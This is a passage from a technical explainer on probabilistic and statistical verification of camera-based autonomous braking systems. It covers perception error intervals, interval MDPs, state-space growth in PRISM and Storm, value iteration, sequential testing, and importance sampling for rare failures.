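| 10 m | 8,619 | 0.016 | 0.245 | 0.261 |

The total margin is smallest for bins of 1 to 2 m. With 5 m bins, the margin is 0.149, of which 0.124 comes from the widening and would remain however many frames were collected. Engineers with this much data would do better to use narrower bins than to collect more frames.

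The amount of data becomes a problem when the detection rate depends on more than distance. If the engineers also distinguish four speeds and five lateral positions of the obstacle, there are 840 bins instead of 42. To keep a sampling margin of ±0.015 at a detection rate of 0.9, they would need about 5.4 million frames, 30 times as many as before. Most of the increase comes from having 20 times as many bins, since the stricter confidence level for each interval raises the number of frames per bin by only about half.

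Proving that a detector is very good also takes a lot of data. To show that its miss rate in one of 42 bins is below 0.1%, engineers need about 7,400 independent frames from that bin, with no misses.

### The synthetic detector

To test the method against a known answer, Cleaveland and colleagues first replaced the neural network with a random detector. Its detection probability at distance x was

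p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.1 · (x − 35)))

so it detected an obstacle at 35 m half the time and one at 13 m about 90% of the time. The car started 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. They compared five perception models over a range of bin widths:

| Perception model | Range of safety probabilities |
|---|---|
| Single estimated rate per bin | Behaved like the unwidened intervals, but with narrower ranges |
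| Clopper-Pearson intervals without widening | Contained the simulated value only for very small bins |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals with widening | Contained the simulated value at every bin width |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic regression | Almost identical to the result from the true rates |
| True detection rates | Served as the reference |

Even the models with a single rate per bin gave a range of safety probabilities, because the grid of the controller-plant model introduces non-determinism. That range was not enough to make these models conservative.

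The result for the unwidened intervals fits the table of margins above. In a 5 m bin near 35 m, the detection rate at the far edge is about 0.06 below the bin's average, while the sampling margin with the CARLA data volume would be only 0.025. The interval therefore excludes the rate for a car at the far edge, and more data would move its lower end further from that rate. The full method avoids this, but its bounds are less precise, and Cleaveland and colleagues describe them as quite conservative for the larger bins.

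This experiment is an easy test for the third step because the true detection curve is logistic. A logistic regression can reproduce it almost perfectly, so the estimated change within each bin is bound to be nearly right.

### YOLO11 in CARLA

The second experiment used YOLO11, a recent version of the YOLO detector, in the CARLA simulator. The car crashed in 330 of 500 braking runs (see the first section), so its estimated probability of safety is between about 0.30 and 0.38.

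The confidence intervals of the logistic regression did worse in this experiment than in the synthetic one, covering the actual detection rates less often than Cleaveland and colleagues wanted, because the detection rate of a real network does not follow a logistic curve exactly. The intervals measure only the uncertainty about which logistic curve fits best. With 181,000 frames that uncertainty is very small, even if no logistic curve fits the detector. The method therefore uses the regression only to estimate the change within a bin and takes the rate itself from the counts.

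The reference value from the braking runs is itself uncertain by eight percentage points. A model with a minimum safety probability of 0.45 would clearly not be conservative for this car, but 500 runs are too few to tell whether one with a minimum of 0.35 would be.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The proof assumes that δ(s) is at least as large as the true change in the detection rate across the bin. In a footnote, Cleaveland and colleagues say the assumption was "largely upheld" in their case studies and leave studying it theoretically to future work. The confidence level of the final result does not account for the chance that the assumption is wrong.

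A logistic curve with distance as its only input can only rise or only fall, so it cannot represent a detector that improves as the car approaches and then gets worse at close range, when the obstacle no longer fits in the picture. It also smooths out sudden changes. Suppose the detection rate drops from 0.95 to 0.55 halfway through a bin because a bridge casts a shadow on the road. The average in the bin is 0.75. If the fitted curve changes by only 0.03 there and the sampling margin is 0.02, the interval is 0.70 to 0.80, which contains neither actual rate.

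Engineers can look for such cases by splitting a bin in half and comparing the detection rates of the two halves. If the rates differ by clearly more than δ, the assumption is false for that bin. A narrow dip in the detection rate may still go unnoticed if few frames fall inside it.

The Clopper-Pearson formula treats the frames in a bin as independent observations, but errors in successive frames are correlated. The 181,000 frames come from only 500 runs, about 360 from each, and each run contributes eight or nine frames to a 5 m bin.

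A cautious alternative is to pick one frame at random from each run in each bin. There are then 500 observations per bin, and they are independent if the runs are. For a detection rate of 0.9, the intervals change as follows:

| Bin width | All frames treated as independent | One frame per run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.88–0.91 | 0.85–0.94 |
| 1 m | 0.86–0.93 | 0.84–0.94 |

The interval for 5 m bins becomes about three times as wide, while the interval for 1 m bins widens by only a third. The right width lies between the two columns, since several frames from one run contain somewhat more information than a single frame. If the correlation between frames from the same run and bin is 0.5, the 4,310 frames in a 5 m bin give as much information as about 900 independent frames, and the margin is about ±0.03 instead of ±0.015.

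When precision depends only on the number of runs, narrowing the bins barely reduces it, because every run passes through every bin. Recording long approaches also becomes wasteful, because the braking test starts at 50 m and its result depends only on the bins below that distance. The 500 runs cover 105 km in total. Driving the same distance as 2,100 runs of 50 m, with new conditions in each run, would reduce the margin for 5 m bins from ±0.04 to about ±0.02, even with only one frame per run.

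**Errors that persist.** Correlation also affects the model itself, and wider sampling intervals do not fix this. The interval MDP does not record earlier detections. At each step, the detection rate may take any value in the bin's interval, so the bound also covers a detector whose rate varies between images but stays inside the interval. After a miss, however, the rate for the same obstacle can be far outside the interval.

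In the previous section's example with hard and easy obstacles, the average miss rate is 20%, but a second miss follows the first with probability 0.65. With 4,310 independent frames, the interval for the miss rate would be about 0.18 to 0.22. The model's worst case for three misses in a row is then 0.22³, or about 1%, while the actual probability is 10.3%.

The 2021 braking model of Cleaveland and colleagues did include memory. They used 180,500 frames from 500 runs, almost the same amount of data as in 2025, to estimate a separate detection rate for each combination of the last three outcomes within each 10 m bin. They did not compute intervals for these rates, whereas the 2025 model includes intervals but no memory.

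Combining the two would take far more data. With 5 m bins and eight possible histories, there are 336 intervals, and some histories are rare. If the detector misses 10% of images independently, three misses in a row precede only one frame in a thousand, or about four frames per bin. Even if the network detected the obstacle in all four, the interval's lower bound would be 0.09. Real misses cluster, so there would be more such frames, but they would come from few runs. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) takes an intermediate approach. It also uses confidence intervals to build an interval MDP, but each state combines the true state with the network's estimate of it, so the next estimate can depend on the present one.

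Cleaveland and colleagues recorded the frames for the 2025 table at 6 m/s, but the car in the braking test started at 20 m/s. A table that depends only on distance assumes that speed, which is also part of the car's state, has no effect on detection. The regression cannot test this assumption because all its data come from one speed. A faster car may produce more motion blur, and hard braking tilts the camera downwards.

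Images are also spaced farther apart at higher speed. At the table's rate of about ten frames per second, a car takes an image every 0.6 m at 6 m/s and every 2 m at 20 m/s. Successive images differ more at the higher speed, and misses may be less likely to persist. A table with memory built from the slow runs would therefore not be valid for the fast ones, even if the average detection rate at each distance were the same. Recording frames at several speeds up to 20 m/s would address this gap. Other differences between the recorded frames and the road, such as new weather or unfamiliar obstacles, need checks during deployment.

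## Why probabilistic model checking becomes expensive

The perception half of the model needs a lot of data, and the controller-plant half needs a lot of computation. Engineers divide distance and speed into cells, and the model records only which cell the car is in. Most of the computation required for checking comes from this loss of information.

### From a continuous road to a grid

Take the cell that covers distances from 100 to 101 m and speeds from 20 to 20.5 m/s. The car brakes at 3.2 m/s² and the time step is 1 s. In one step it travels between 20 and 20.5 m, so it ends up between 79.5 and 81 m from the obstacle. Its speed falls to between 16.8 and 17.3 m/s. With a grid of 1 m and 0.5 m/s, the car can land in four cells:

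| Next distance | Next speed | Share of the starting cell that leads there |
|---|---|---|
| 80–81 m | 17–17.5 m/s | 39% |
| 80–81 m | 16.5–17 m/s | 36% |
| 79–80 m | 17–17.5 m/s | 21% |
| 79–80 m | 16.5–17 m/s | 4% |

These shares are not probabilities, because the car may be more likely to be in one part of the starting cell than in another. The choice of transition is therefore nondeterministic. In their 2021 braking model, Cleaveland and colleagues give each transition its own action label, so a scheduler can pick any of the four, including the one that only 4% of the starting cell leads to.

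The perception model later supplies probabilities for detections and misses, but these don't determine which cell the car reaches next. Cleaveland and colleagues call this remaining choice reachability non-determinism. For example, after a miss the car keeps its speed and can land in either of two cells. If one of the controller's thresholds falls inside a cell, the model being checked must also include the transitions for both braking levels.

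With four choices at each step, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of choices over ten steps. Many of these sequences end in the same cell. For example, the 64 possible sequences over three braking steps from the starting cell above end in only 19 different cells.

The real car can reach only five of those 19. The other 14 appear because the model records only which cell the car is in after each step, not where in the cell it is. A car at the slow edge of a cell can therefore continue in the model as if it had been at the fast edge, and this can happen at every step.

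*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* measures this effect in its two case studies. The interval MDP included every trajectory observed in the simulated system, but it had about five transitions out of a state for each one that occurred in that system, and the model checker had to consider them all.

### How the number of states grows

For the braking car, 160 distance cells and 40 speed cells give 6,400 combinations. Each combination can occur with any of eight detection histories for the last three images, so the model has 51,200 states.

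This model is small compared with the 10 to 100 million states that PRISM's default method can normally handle on a typical PC, according to the tool's FAQ. But each added variable multiplies the number of states. If the obstacle is another car with 40 speed cells of its own, the model has about 2 million states. Adding 20 lateral positions brings the total to 41 million. Halving the cell width in all four dimensions would multiply that by 16.

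The second case study of Cleaveland and colleagues shows the same growth more plainly. Several water tanks drain at a constant rate, and a controller refills one at a time according to water levels estimated by a learned perception component. No tank may run empty or overflow. With 100 levels per tank, the number of combinations is 100 to the power of the number of tanks:

| Tanks | Combinations of water levels |
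|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 million |
| 4 | 100 million |
| 5 | 10 billion |

A four-tank model reaches the upper end of the sizes PRISM normally handles, even before it records which tank the controller is filling. The perception model has 15 possible errors per tank, so three tanks can produce 3,375 combinations of readings in a single step. Engineers call this growth state-space explosion.

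Bookkeeping variables, such as a time counter, multiply the number of states just as physical variables do. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), a model race car has 15 × 17 positions and 8 headings, or 2,040 combinations. A counter with 30 time steps raises this to 61,200 for a single section of the track. The PRISM program also takes three steps (perception, controller, movement) for every step of the car, which adds intermediate states.

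### Value iteration

The standard algorithm for the minimum probability of safety is value iteration. It assigns a number V(s) to every state s, starting with 0 for a crash and 1 for all other states. In each round it computes new values from the old ones:

V(s) ← min over all actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. After n rounds, V(s) is the minimum probability of avoiding a crash for the next n steps.

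On the merged braking model from the first section, the algorithm finishes quickly:

| Round | Start (13 or 14 m, 11 m/s) | 3 m, 1 m/s | 2 m, 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.985 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.985 | 0.90 |

In round 2, the start state's two actions have values 0.27 and 0.30, and the algorithm keeps the lower one. Round 3 changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

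Cleaveland and colleagues counted 11,664 schedulers in a tiny braking model that starts 9 m from the obstacle at 1.2 m/s. Value iteration avoids listing the schedulers by storing one value for each state and reusing it for every sequence of choices that leads there. For twenty states with two choices each, it compares only 40 numbers per round.

The computation in each round is proportional to the number of transitions, and non-determinism adds transitions in two ways. A state of the braking model has six transitions (four after a detection, two after a miss) instead of the two it would have if the next cell were certain. The extra transitions also lead to cells that the real car cannot reach from that state, and those cells have transitions of their own. When Cleaveland and colleagues removed most of the non-deterministic choices, checking became about ten times faster, and up to a hundred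 times faster for the water tanks.

Computing time also depends on the number of rounds. The real braking car always stops or crashes, so its values settle within as many rounds as there are steps in the longest run. A system that can return to an earlier state may need far more rounds, and coarse cells can create such loops even if the real system has none. By default, PRISM stops when values change by less than one part in a million between rounds, and reports an error if this hasn't happened after 10,000 rounds.

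The values in the calculation above decrease toward the answer, so stopping too early overstates safety. Suppose a car remains in the same state with probability 0.999999 at each step, and otherwise is equally likely to stop safely or crash. The true probability of avoiding a crash is 0.5, but the first round lowers the estimate from 1 only to 0.9999995. A tool that applied the same threshold to these values would stop there and return almost 1. PRISM has an option called interval iteration, which runs one calculation from above and another from below and stops only when the two nearly agree. An engineer who needs a conservative bound should use this option for any model with loops.

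### Choosing the cell size

Wide cells keep the model small but lower the safety bound. We can calculate by how much for a simplified version of the braking car.

The car starts 160 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and takes one image per second. It has an independent 50% chance of detecting the obstacle in each image. After the first detection, the car brakes at 3.2 m/s² until it stops, which takes 72.8 m. To stay more than 5 m from the obstacle, the car must detect it from more than 77.8 m away. The car takes five images before that point, at 160, 140, 120, 100 and 80 m, so it is safe with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969.

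In the gridded model, the worst scheduler always moves the car to the nearest and fastest cell available. The results for four grids are as follows:

| Distance cells | Speed cells | Approximate number of cells | Worst-case stopping distance | Minimum probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s | 320,000 | 73.5 m | 0.969 |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 6,400 | 84 m | 0.938 |
| 5 m | 1 m/s | 640 | 100 m | 0.875 |
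| 10 m | 2 m/s | 160 | 180 m | 0 |

On the coarsest grid, the modelled car hits the obstacle even if it detects the obstacle in the first image, whereas the real car would stop 87 m away. Two rounding errors cause the difference, and the scheduler can repeat both at every step. The model rounds the distance travelled up to a whole number of cells, which can add almost 10 m per step. It also rounds the loss of speed down, so a loss of 3.2 m/s becomes 2 m/s. With speed cells of 4 m/s, the loss becomes zero, so the model contains a run in which the car brakes forever without slowing down, and the safety bound is zero from any starting distance.

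Because of the rounding, narrower cells are not always better. Speed cells of 1.6 m/s fit exactly twice into the 3.2 m/s of braking per step, so no braking is lost. Cells of 1.1 m/s also fit only twice, but the modelled car then slows by just 2.2 m/s per step. Engineers can gain precision without extra computation by matching the cells to the braking levels, although the levels of a controller with several may have no suitable common divisor.

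A shorter time step makes the problem worse. At ten images per second, braking lowers the car's speed by only 0.32 m/s per step. This is less than the width of a 0.5 m/s cell, so the model allows the car to brake forever without slowing down. To keep the rounding error per second the same as at one image per second, the cells must be ten times narrower in both dimensions. The model then has 100 times as many cells, and each run has ten times as many steps. At 30 images per second, it would need 900 times as many cells.

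*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* includes a similar test with a simulated agent that moves through a 12 × 12 area towards a waypoint. The agent knows its own position but sees the waypoint's position with random error. The property is that the agent gets within 2 units of the waypoint in 100 steps without hitting a barricade.

| Cell size | Cells | Minimum probability of success | Checking time |
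|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 1.0 | 144 | 0.036 | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 × 0.8 | 225 | 0.067 | 13.8 s |
| 0.75 × 0.75 | 256 | 0.695 | 15.4 s |
| 0.5 × 0.5 | 576 | 0.9998 | 15.4 s |

Only the trend in these figures is reliable. The paper's main experiment also uses cells of 0.5 × 0.5, but its minimum for the same property is 0.69 from the corner of the area and 0.84 from the best of ten starting points, which does not fit the 0.9998 here. The jump between 0.8 and 0.75 is also too large to result only from the number of additional cells, which is 31. As with the braking levels, the position of the cell boundaries probably matters.

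The paper's second case study is the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car must gain momentum in a valley to climb a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from images. The grid has 1,008 cells, and the bound is 0.9991 from two starting states where the car is already near the goal, close to its top speed and only a few steps from finishing. The paper calls scalability the method's most obvious limitation and says that such systems require a careful balance between overly conservative and overly large models.

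A more detailed kind of model can also give tighter bounds from the same cells. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) compares four kinds for systems with random disturbances but no learned perception. Interval MDPs needed little memory but gave looser bounds. The best compromise was a model in which the system moves to a group of cells with a fixed probability, but the choice of cell within the group is left open. The braking model has the same structure, with a detection probability followed by a choice of cell. The computation for the most detailed kind timed out in one case study. Finer grids still tightened the bounds and lengthened the computation.

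### Published sizes and run times

Published run times vary so much that the number of states alone says little about how long a check will take:

| Model | Size | Tool | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet loop, no open choices | At most 388,800 states | PRISM | 0.1 s |
| Agent and waypoint, interval MDP | 576 cells, about 16,000 transitions | PRISM | 120 s to build, 15 s to check |
| Mountain car, interval MDP | 1,008 cells, about 23,000 transitions | PRISM | 300 s to build |
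| Wireless network protocol | 284,446 states | Storm | 1.3 s |
| Largest model in a test set named "mer" | 119,305 states | Storm | 42 s |
| Water tanks with all open choices | Several models | PRISM | Over an hour |

The two Storm results come from *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), a comparison of tools run on a laptop. Both are for long-run averages, which are harder to compute than safety probabilities. The second model has fewer than half as many states as the first but took more than 30 times as long to analyze.

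For the agent and the mountain car, building the model was the slow part. The scripts that build these models have to work out the possible next cells for each combination of state and estimate, then write out thousands of transitions one by one. In contrast, the TaxiNet program describes its whole model with a few general rules.

*IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) contains a direct comparison of tools for interval MDPs. The largest model has tens of millions of transitions, and the task was to compute 200 rounds of value iteration:

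| Tool | Time |
|---|---|
| bmdp-tool | 6,865 s |
| PRISM | 1,235 s |
| IntervalMDP.jl on a processor | 372 s |
| IntervalMDP.jl on a graphics card | 30 s |

The graphics card makes the calculation 41 times faster than PRISM, but it usually has less memory than the main computer. *IntervalMDP.jl* describes memory as a common bottleneck for such tools, and *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) reports that it is often the main one. The time needed to solve a finished interval MDP grows only polynomially with its size, but that size grows exponentially with the number of variables, so faster hardware helps little. Adding one more water tank to the model slows the calculation by more than the factor of 41 gained from the graphics card.

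### What the tools can do about it

PRISM and Storm have several methods for large models, but all of them depend on regularity in the model. A model that combines a vehicle's gridded state space with a measured perception table often has too little regularity.

Symbolic storage uses decision diagrams, which compress a large table by storing identical parts only once. With this method, PRISM has analysed some models with 10 or even 100 billion states. The PRISM manual page *Computation engines* warns that the method often performs poorly when the model or its solution contains many distinct probabilities. Even a perception table with 16 distance bands and 8 histories has up to 128 detection rates. The solution has even less repetition, because almost every combination of distance and speed can have its own probability of safety.

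PRISM's default method compresses the model but stores the values in full. Each list of values takes about 75 MB for 10 million states, and the calculation needs two to four lists. The finest grid in the braking example, combined with a memory of ten images, has about 330 million states, so the lists alone would take 5 to 10 GB.

A reply in *Explicit engine*, a PRISM user discussion thread, explains that symbolic methods also start from all possible combinations of the variables and only then determine which ones the system can reach. If a car can reach only a few of these combinations, building the model state by state may be faster. PRISM supports interval MDPs only with its uncompressed "explicit" method, so engineers who use intervals to account for limited data cannot use symbolic methods, which can handle the largest models.

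**Merging equivalent states.** Two states are equivalent if they have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving to each group of equivalent states. A tool can merge them without changing the result. In the braking model, the majority filter uses only the new outcome and the two before it, so the eight histories would shrink to four if the detection rate did not depend on earlier images. But Cleaveland and colleagues measured a separate rate for each of the eight, so the tool cannot merge any of them. Cells at different distances are rarely equivalent either, because the car has a different number of images left at each distance.

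In the tests in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), merging states was extremely effective for models with a compact decision diagram and few distinct states after the merge. But Storm's standard uncompressed method was the most reliable of its three main methods, solving 73 of 96 test problems.

**Partial exploration.** Some tools build only the part of the model that noticeably affects the result. If a branch has a probability of one in a billion, the tool can count it as a crash without exploring it, which raises the computed crash probability by at most one in a billion. This shortcut doesn't work for open choices, which have no probability. A scheduler can take any of them with certainty, so the tool can ignore one only after showing that another is at least as bad.

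In *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, the partial-exploration tool PET was faster than Storm on only one of 20 models, the "mer" model in the table above, and by less than a second. On a consensus protocol with about 105,000 states, PET took 75 minutes and Storm took 5 seconds. PET may do better on safety probabilities than on long-run averages, but it would still need a model in which only a small part affects the result, and in the braking model the worst case depends on cells along the whole approach.

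**Abstraction refinement** starts with a very coarse model and computes lower and upper bounds. If the bounds don't show whether the requirement holds, it splits some of the states and recomputes them. For the braking car, it could keep wide cells where the car is certain to stop or certain to crash, and use narrow ones only near the boundary between the two. It works best when the requirement is a fixed limit. On the 5 m grid in the braking example, the bound of 0.875 proves a safety probability of at least 0.85 without refinement. To prove 0.95, the tool would have to refine the grid until the model car could still stop after a first detection at the fifth image, where the real car has only 2.2 m to spare.

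Storm's version of this method works only on discrete-time models and computes only the probability of reaching a given set of states. The braking requirement fits both restrictions. Storm's developers recommend the method for models that are gigantic or infinite but well structured. The paper on the mountain car uses cells of equal size and lists adaptive cells as future work. Refinement also cannot correct for a lack of perception data, because narrower cells do not narrow the intervals for the detection rates.

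## How many simulation runs statistical model checking needs

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of safety from the proportion of simulation runs that are safe. The number of runs it needs depends on the permitted error ε and the required confidence 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, an estimate of 0.93 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.92 to 0.94. The runs must be independent, and every random choice in them must have a definite probability. A model with unresolved choices also needs a way to pick schedulers to resolve them.

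*Statistical Model Checking based Validation* (Barbier, Quilbeuf and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps for validating an autonomous car that crosses intersections in the CARLA simulator. Experts first choose the performance measures. Engineers then decide what varies at random, such as the other vehicle's type, starting position and speed. They also write the success criteria in temporal logic with a time limit, so that every run gives a yes or no. The resulting probability applies only to the mix of situations the engineers chose.

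### Runs needed for a given error

In 1959, the statistician Okamoto proved that the estimate from N runs exceeds the true probability by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2Nε²). The same limit applies to underestimates, so the probability of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this to δ or less and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the engineers need 18,445 runs. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, they need 461. Halving the error quadruples the number of runs, while raising the confidence adds far fewer. At ε = 0.01, going from 95% to 99.5% confidence requires about 62% more runs.

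The formula does not include the number of states, so a braking model with 330 million states needs the same 18,445 runs as the merged model with a handful of states. The simulator has to store only the current state. Statistical tools can easily beat exhaustive ones in competitions that accept statistical answers, according to *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024).

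Okamoto's bound overestimates the number of runs needed. With exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) intervals, Budde and colleagues need at most 9,701 runs for the same error and confidence. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, prove that these intervals are widest when exactly half the runs succeed, so engineers can calculate the maximum number of runs needed before they start. The intervals are much narrower when the proportion of successful runs is far from one half. For the 300 braking runs with 20 crashes, the exact interval for the collision probability is 0.04 to 0.10, while Okamoto's bound gives 0 to 0.145.

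*What Are the Odds?* also reports savings of up to two orders of magnitude, but for a different use of simulation, in which a tool estimates the transition probabilities of an MDP and then checks the learned model. Part of the saving comes from skipping transitions that cannot affect the result.

Some tools produce confidence intervals that contain the true value less often than stated. For example, the textbook interval based on the normal distribution has zero width whenever all the runs have the same outcome. If a car fails once in 1,000 runs on average, 61% of batches of 500 runs will contain no failures and so produce a zero-width interval. In a comparable test that estimated an average dominated by one rare outcome, Budde and colleagues found that a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only about 39% of the time.

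They also surveyed the default settings of the available tools. Five of the eight tools that accept a fixed number of runs use a method with a proven guarantee, but only two of the ten that accept a required precision do. PRISM's default method has no such guarantee in either case, so an assessor should check which interval a reported result uses.

Meggendorfer and colleagues also considered a corrected version of the Wilson interval, another standard formula, reliable. In the later paper with Budde, they warn that its coverage is slightly too low for probabilities near 0 or 1 at high confidence levels. Safety probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1, so the exact interval is the better choice.

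### Stopping early

An assessor who only needs to know whether the car meets a required probability of safety can often stop much sooner by using the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a ratio after every run. Suppose the required probability is 0.90 and the engineers choose a margin of 0.03. The test then compares the hypotheses that the car's probability of safety is 0.87 and that it is 0.93. The ratio starts at 1. Each safe run multiplies it by 0.87/0.93, or about 0.94, and each failure multiplies it by 0.13/0.07, or about 1.86. With error probabilities of 1%, the assessor accepts the car when the ratio falls to 1/99 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 99.

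A car that never fails passes the test after 69 runs. The car from the 2025 braking test, which crashed in two thirds of its runs, would fail the test after about a dozen. If the true probability is inside the margin, the test may take hundreds of runs and give either answer.

Kim, Kim and Kim, in *Statistical Model Checking for Safety Critical Hybrid Systems*, compared four statistical methods on a car's fuel controller with randomly failing sensors. The requirement was that the fuel supply never stop for a full second within 100 seconds. The estimated probability of meeting it was about 0.89. With the same margin and error probabilities as above, two of the methods gave these results:

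| Required probability | Average runs, fixed plan | Average runs, sequential test | Sequential verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 858 | 49 | Met |
| 0.70 | 1,002 | 93 | Met |
| 0.90 | 469 | 484 | Not met |
| 0.99 | 5 | 6 | Met (wrong) |

The fixed plan sets a maximum number of runs in advance and stops once the verdict is certain. The sequential test needed far fewer runs when the requirement was well below the true probability, but saved no runs when the requirement was 0.90. The verdict at 0.99 was wrong because the margin puts the upper hypothesis at 1.02, which is not a probability. If the test uses 1 instead, the first failure leads to a division by zero. For a requirement of 0.9999, the margin must be smaller than 0.0001. With a margin of 0.00005, even a car that never fails needs about 46,000 runs to pass.

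*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses early stopping in driving simulation to determine whether a skilled and attentive human driver would fail to prevent a given collision more than half the time. It allows a 1% probability of a wrong conclusion, which requires at least seven runs. If both outcomes are equally likely, the probability of six collisions in a row is about 1.6%, and the probability of seven is about 0.8%. The method stops at 100 runs because testing a scenario close to the threshold could otherwise continue almost indefinitely.

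Engineers cannot get a valid sequential method by recomputing an exact confidence interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough. The interval's width depends on the estimate, so this rule tends to stop when the estimate happens to be too extreme. Budde and colleagues suggest running a first batch to get a rough estimate, then using that estimate to calculate the size of a second batch. They divide the permitted error probability between the two batches.

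### Rare failures

An error of 0.01 is too large for a car that should fail less than once in 10,000 runs. Engineers often simulate such a car and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, all N runs are safe with probability (1 − p)^N. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, (1 − p)^N must be at most 0.05, so N must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or about 3/p.

The computing time depends on the simulator. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports about 80 frames per second on a workstation with a mid-range graphics card. The camera takes 20 images per second, so a ten-second run has 200 images and takes about 2.5 s, not counting the network's own computation or the time to reset the scene. Commercial software can be much slower. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*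 (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested a self-driving truck's software and needed about 47 s per run, even though they gave its planner noisy vehicle positions instead of camera images.

| Failure rate to be shown | Runs without failure | Time at 2.5 s per run | Time at 47 s per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 12 minutes | 4 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 21 hours | 16 days |
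| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million | 87 days | 4.5 years |

The runs are independent, so a hundred machines could finish the slowest case in about 16 days. At $1.20 an hour, the price Warner and colleagues give for a cloud machine, this would cost about $47,000. A manufacturer could afford that once, but the result applies to only one version of the software.

A car's true failure rate must also be far below the limit for the car to pass reliably. If the rate is half the limit, the car completes the required runs without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, its rate must be about 58 times lower than the limit. The engineers could allow one failure, but for a limit of 1 in 10,000 they would then need about 47,400 runs instead of 29,956.

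Estimating a rare failure rate p takes more runs than showing that it is below a limit. For a relative standard error r, it takes about 1/(p · r²) runs. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports 707.2 million runs of one intersection scenario in HighwayEnv, a simple driving simulator. They produced 1,028 failures, a rate of 1.45 in a million with a relative standard error of about 3%. The runs were part of a three-week job on a computer cluster. At 2.5 s each, they would take a single machine 56 years.

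### Importance sampling and importance splitting

Both methods produce failures more often and then correct the estimate for the increased frequency. For example, if a car crashes when its detector misses the obstacle in three successive images, and each miss has an independent probability of 0.01, the crash probability is 0.01³, or one in a million.

**Importance sampling** changes the probabilities in the simulator. If the detector misses half the time instead of 1% of the time, one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash counts as (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008 of a crash, because the run is that much less likely under the real probabilities. The average is 1/8 × 0.000008, which is again one in a million. With 1,000 runs, the relative standard error is about 8%. Plain simulation would need about 143 million runs for the same precision.

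**Importance splitting** leaves the probabilities unchanged but restarts runs from states that are closer to failure. The engineers simulate 10,000 cars up to the first image, and about 100 cars miss the obstacle. They start 10,000 new runs from these 100 states, and about 100 of those runs miss the obstacle again in the second image. They then repeat the step for the third image. Multiplying the three proportions gives about 0.01³, or one in a million. The 30,000 partial runs give a relative standard error of about 17%. Plain simulation would need about 34 million complete runs to reach the same precision.

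Both methods need a guide to the runs that are likely to fail. Sampling uses the changed probabilities, while splitting uses an importance function, which gives higher values to states from which failure is more likely. In the example, the number of misses so far is an ideal importance function. Distance alone would work poorly because, at a given distance, it gives the same value to a car that is already braking and a car that has missed the obstacle twice. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) reports a similar problem in models with timers, where guides that ignore the timers are ineffective if the failure depends on unlikely timing. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) adds that how efficient splitting is depends strongly on the levels at which runs are restarted.

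A guide that overlooks one cause of failure can produce a precise but wrong estimate. Suppose that dense fog occurs in one run in 100,000 and always hides the obstacle. The true crash probability is then about 11 in a million. If the sampler raises the miss rate in clear weather but leaves the frequency of fog unchanged, 99% of batches of 1,000 runs contain no fog and give estimates close to one in a million. In the remaining 1%, a single foggy run raises the estimate to about one in a thousand. The average over many batches is correct, but an engineer who runs one batch will almost certainly report about one-eleventh of the true crash probability, with a small standard error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error guarantee holds for a finite number of runs.

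### Guides for systems with learned perception

A camera and neural network make it harder to find a good guide. Distance and speed indicate how dangerous a missed detection would be, but not whether the network is about to miss one, which may depend on glare or the colour of the car ahead. Importance sampling also needs the probability of each detection to compute its weights, but a network that processes a rendered image returns only an output, not its probability. In splitting, if the weather is fixed at the start and nothing else in the scene is random, all the copies restarted from one state receive the same images and make the same errors.

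One solution is to replace the camera and network with a perception error model, as engineers do for probabilistic model checking. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, trained such a model on a YOLO detector's results for 37,498 obstacles in real traffic images. It predicts the probability of detection from an obstacle's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion. It also removes the need to render images, which they say makes simulation take about ten times as much computation.

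They tested it in CARLA on a car that follows another at 70 km/h and must brake when the other stops. Their method starts with a sampler close to the modelled detection rates and runs 100 simulations. It then adjusts the sampler so that the most dangerous of these runs become more common, and repeats this ten times before a final batch of 100 runs. They compared it with plain simulation and with a sampler that always detects the obstacle half the time:

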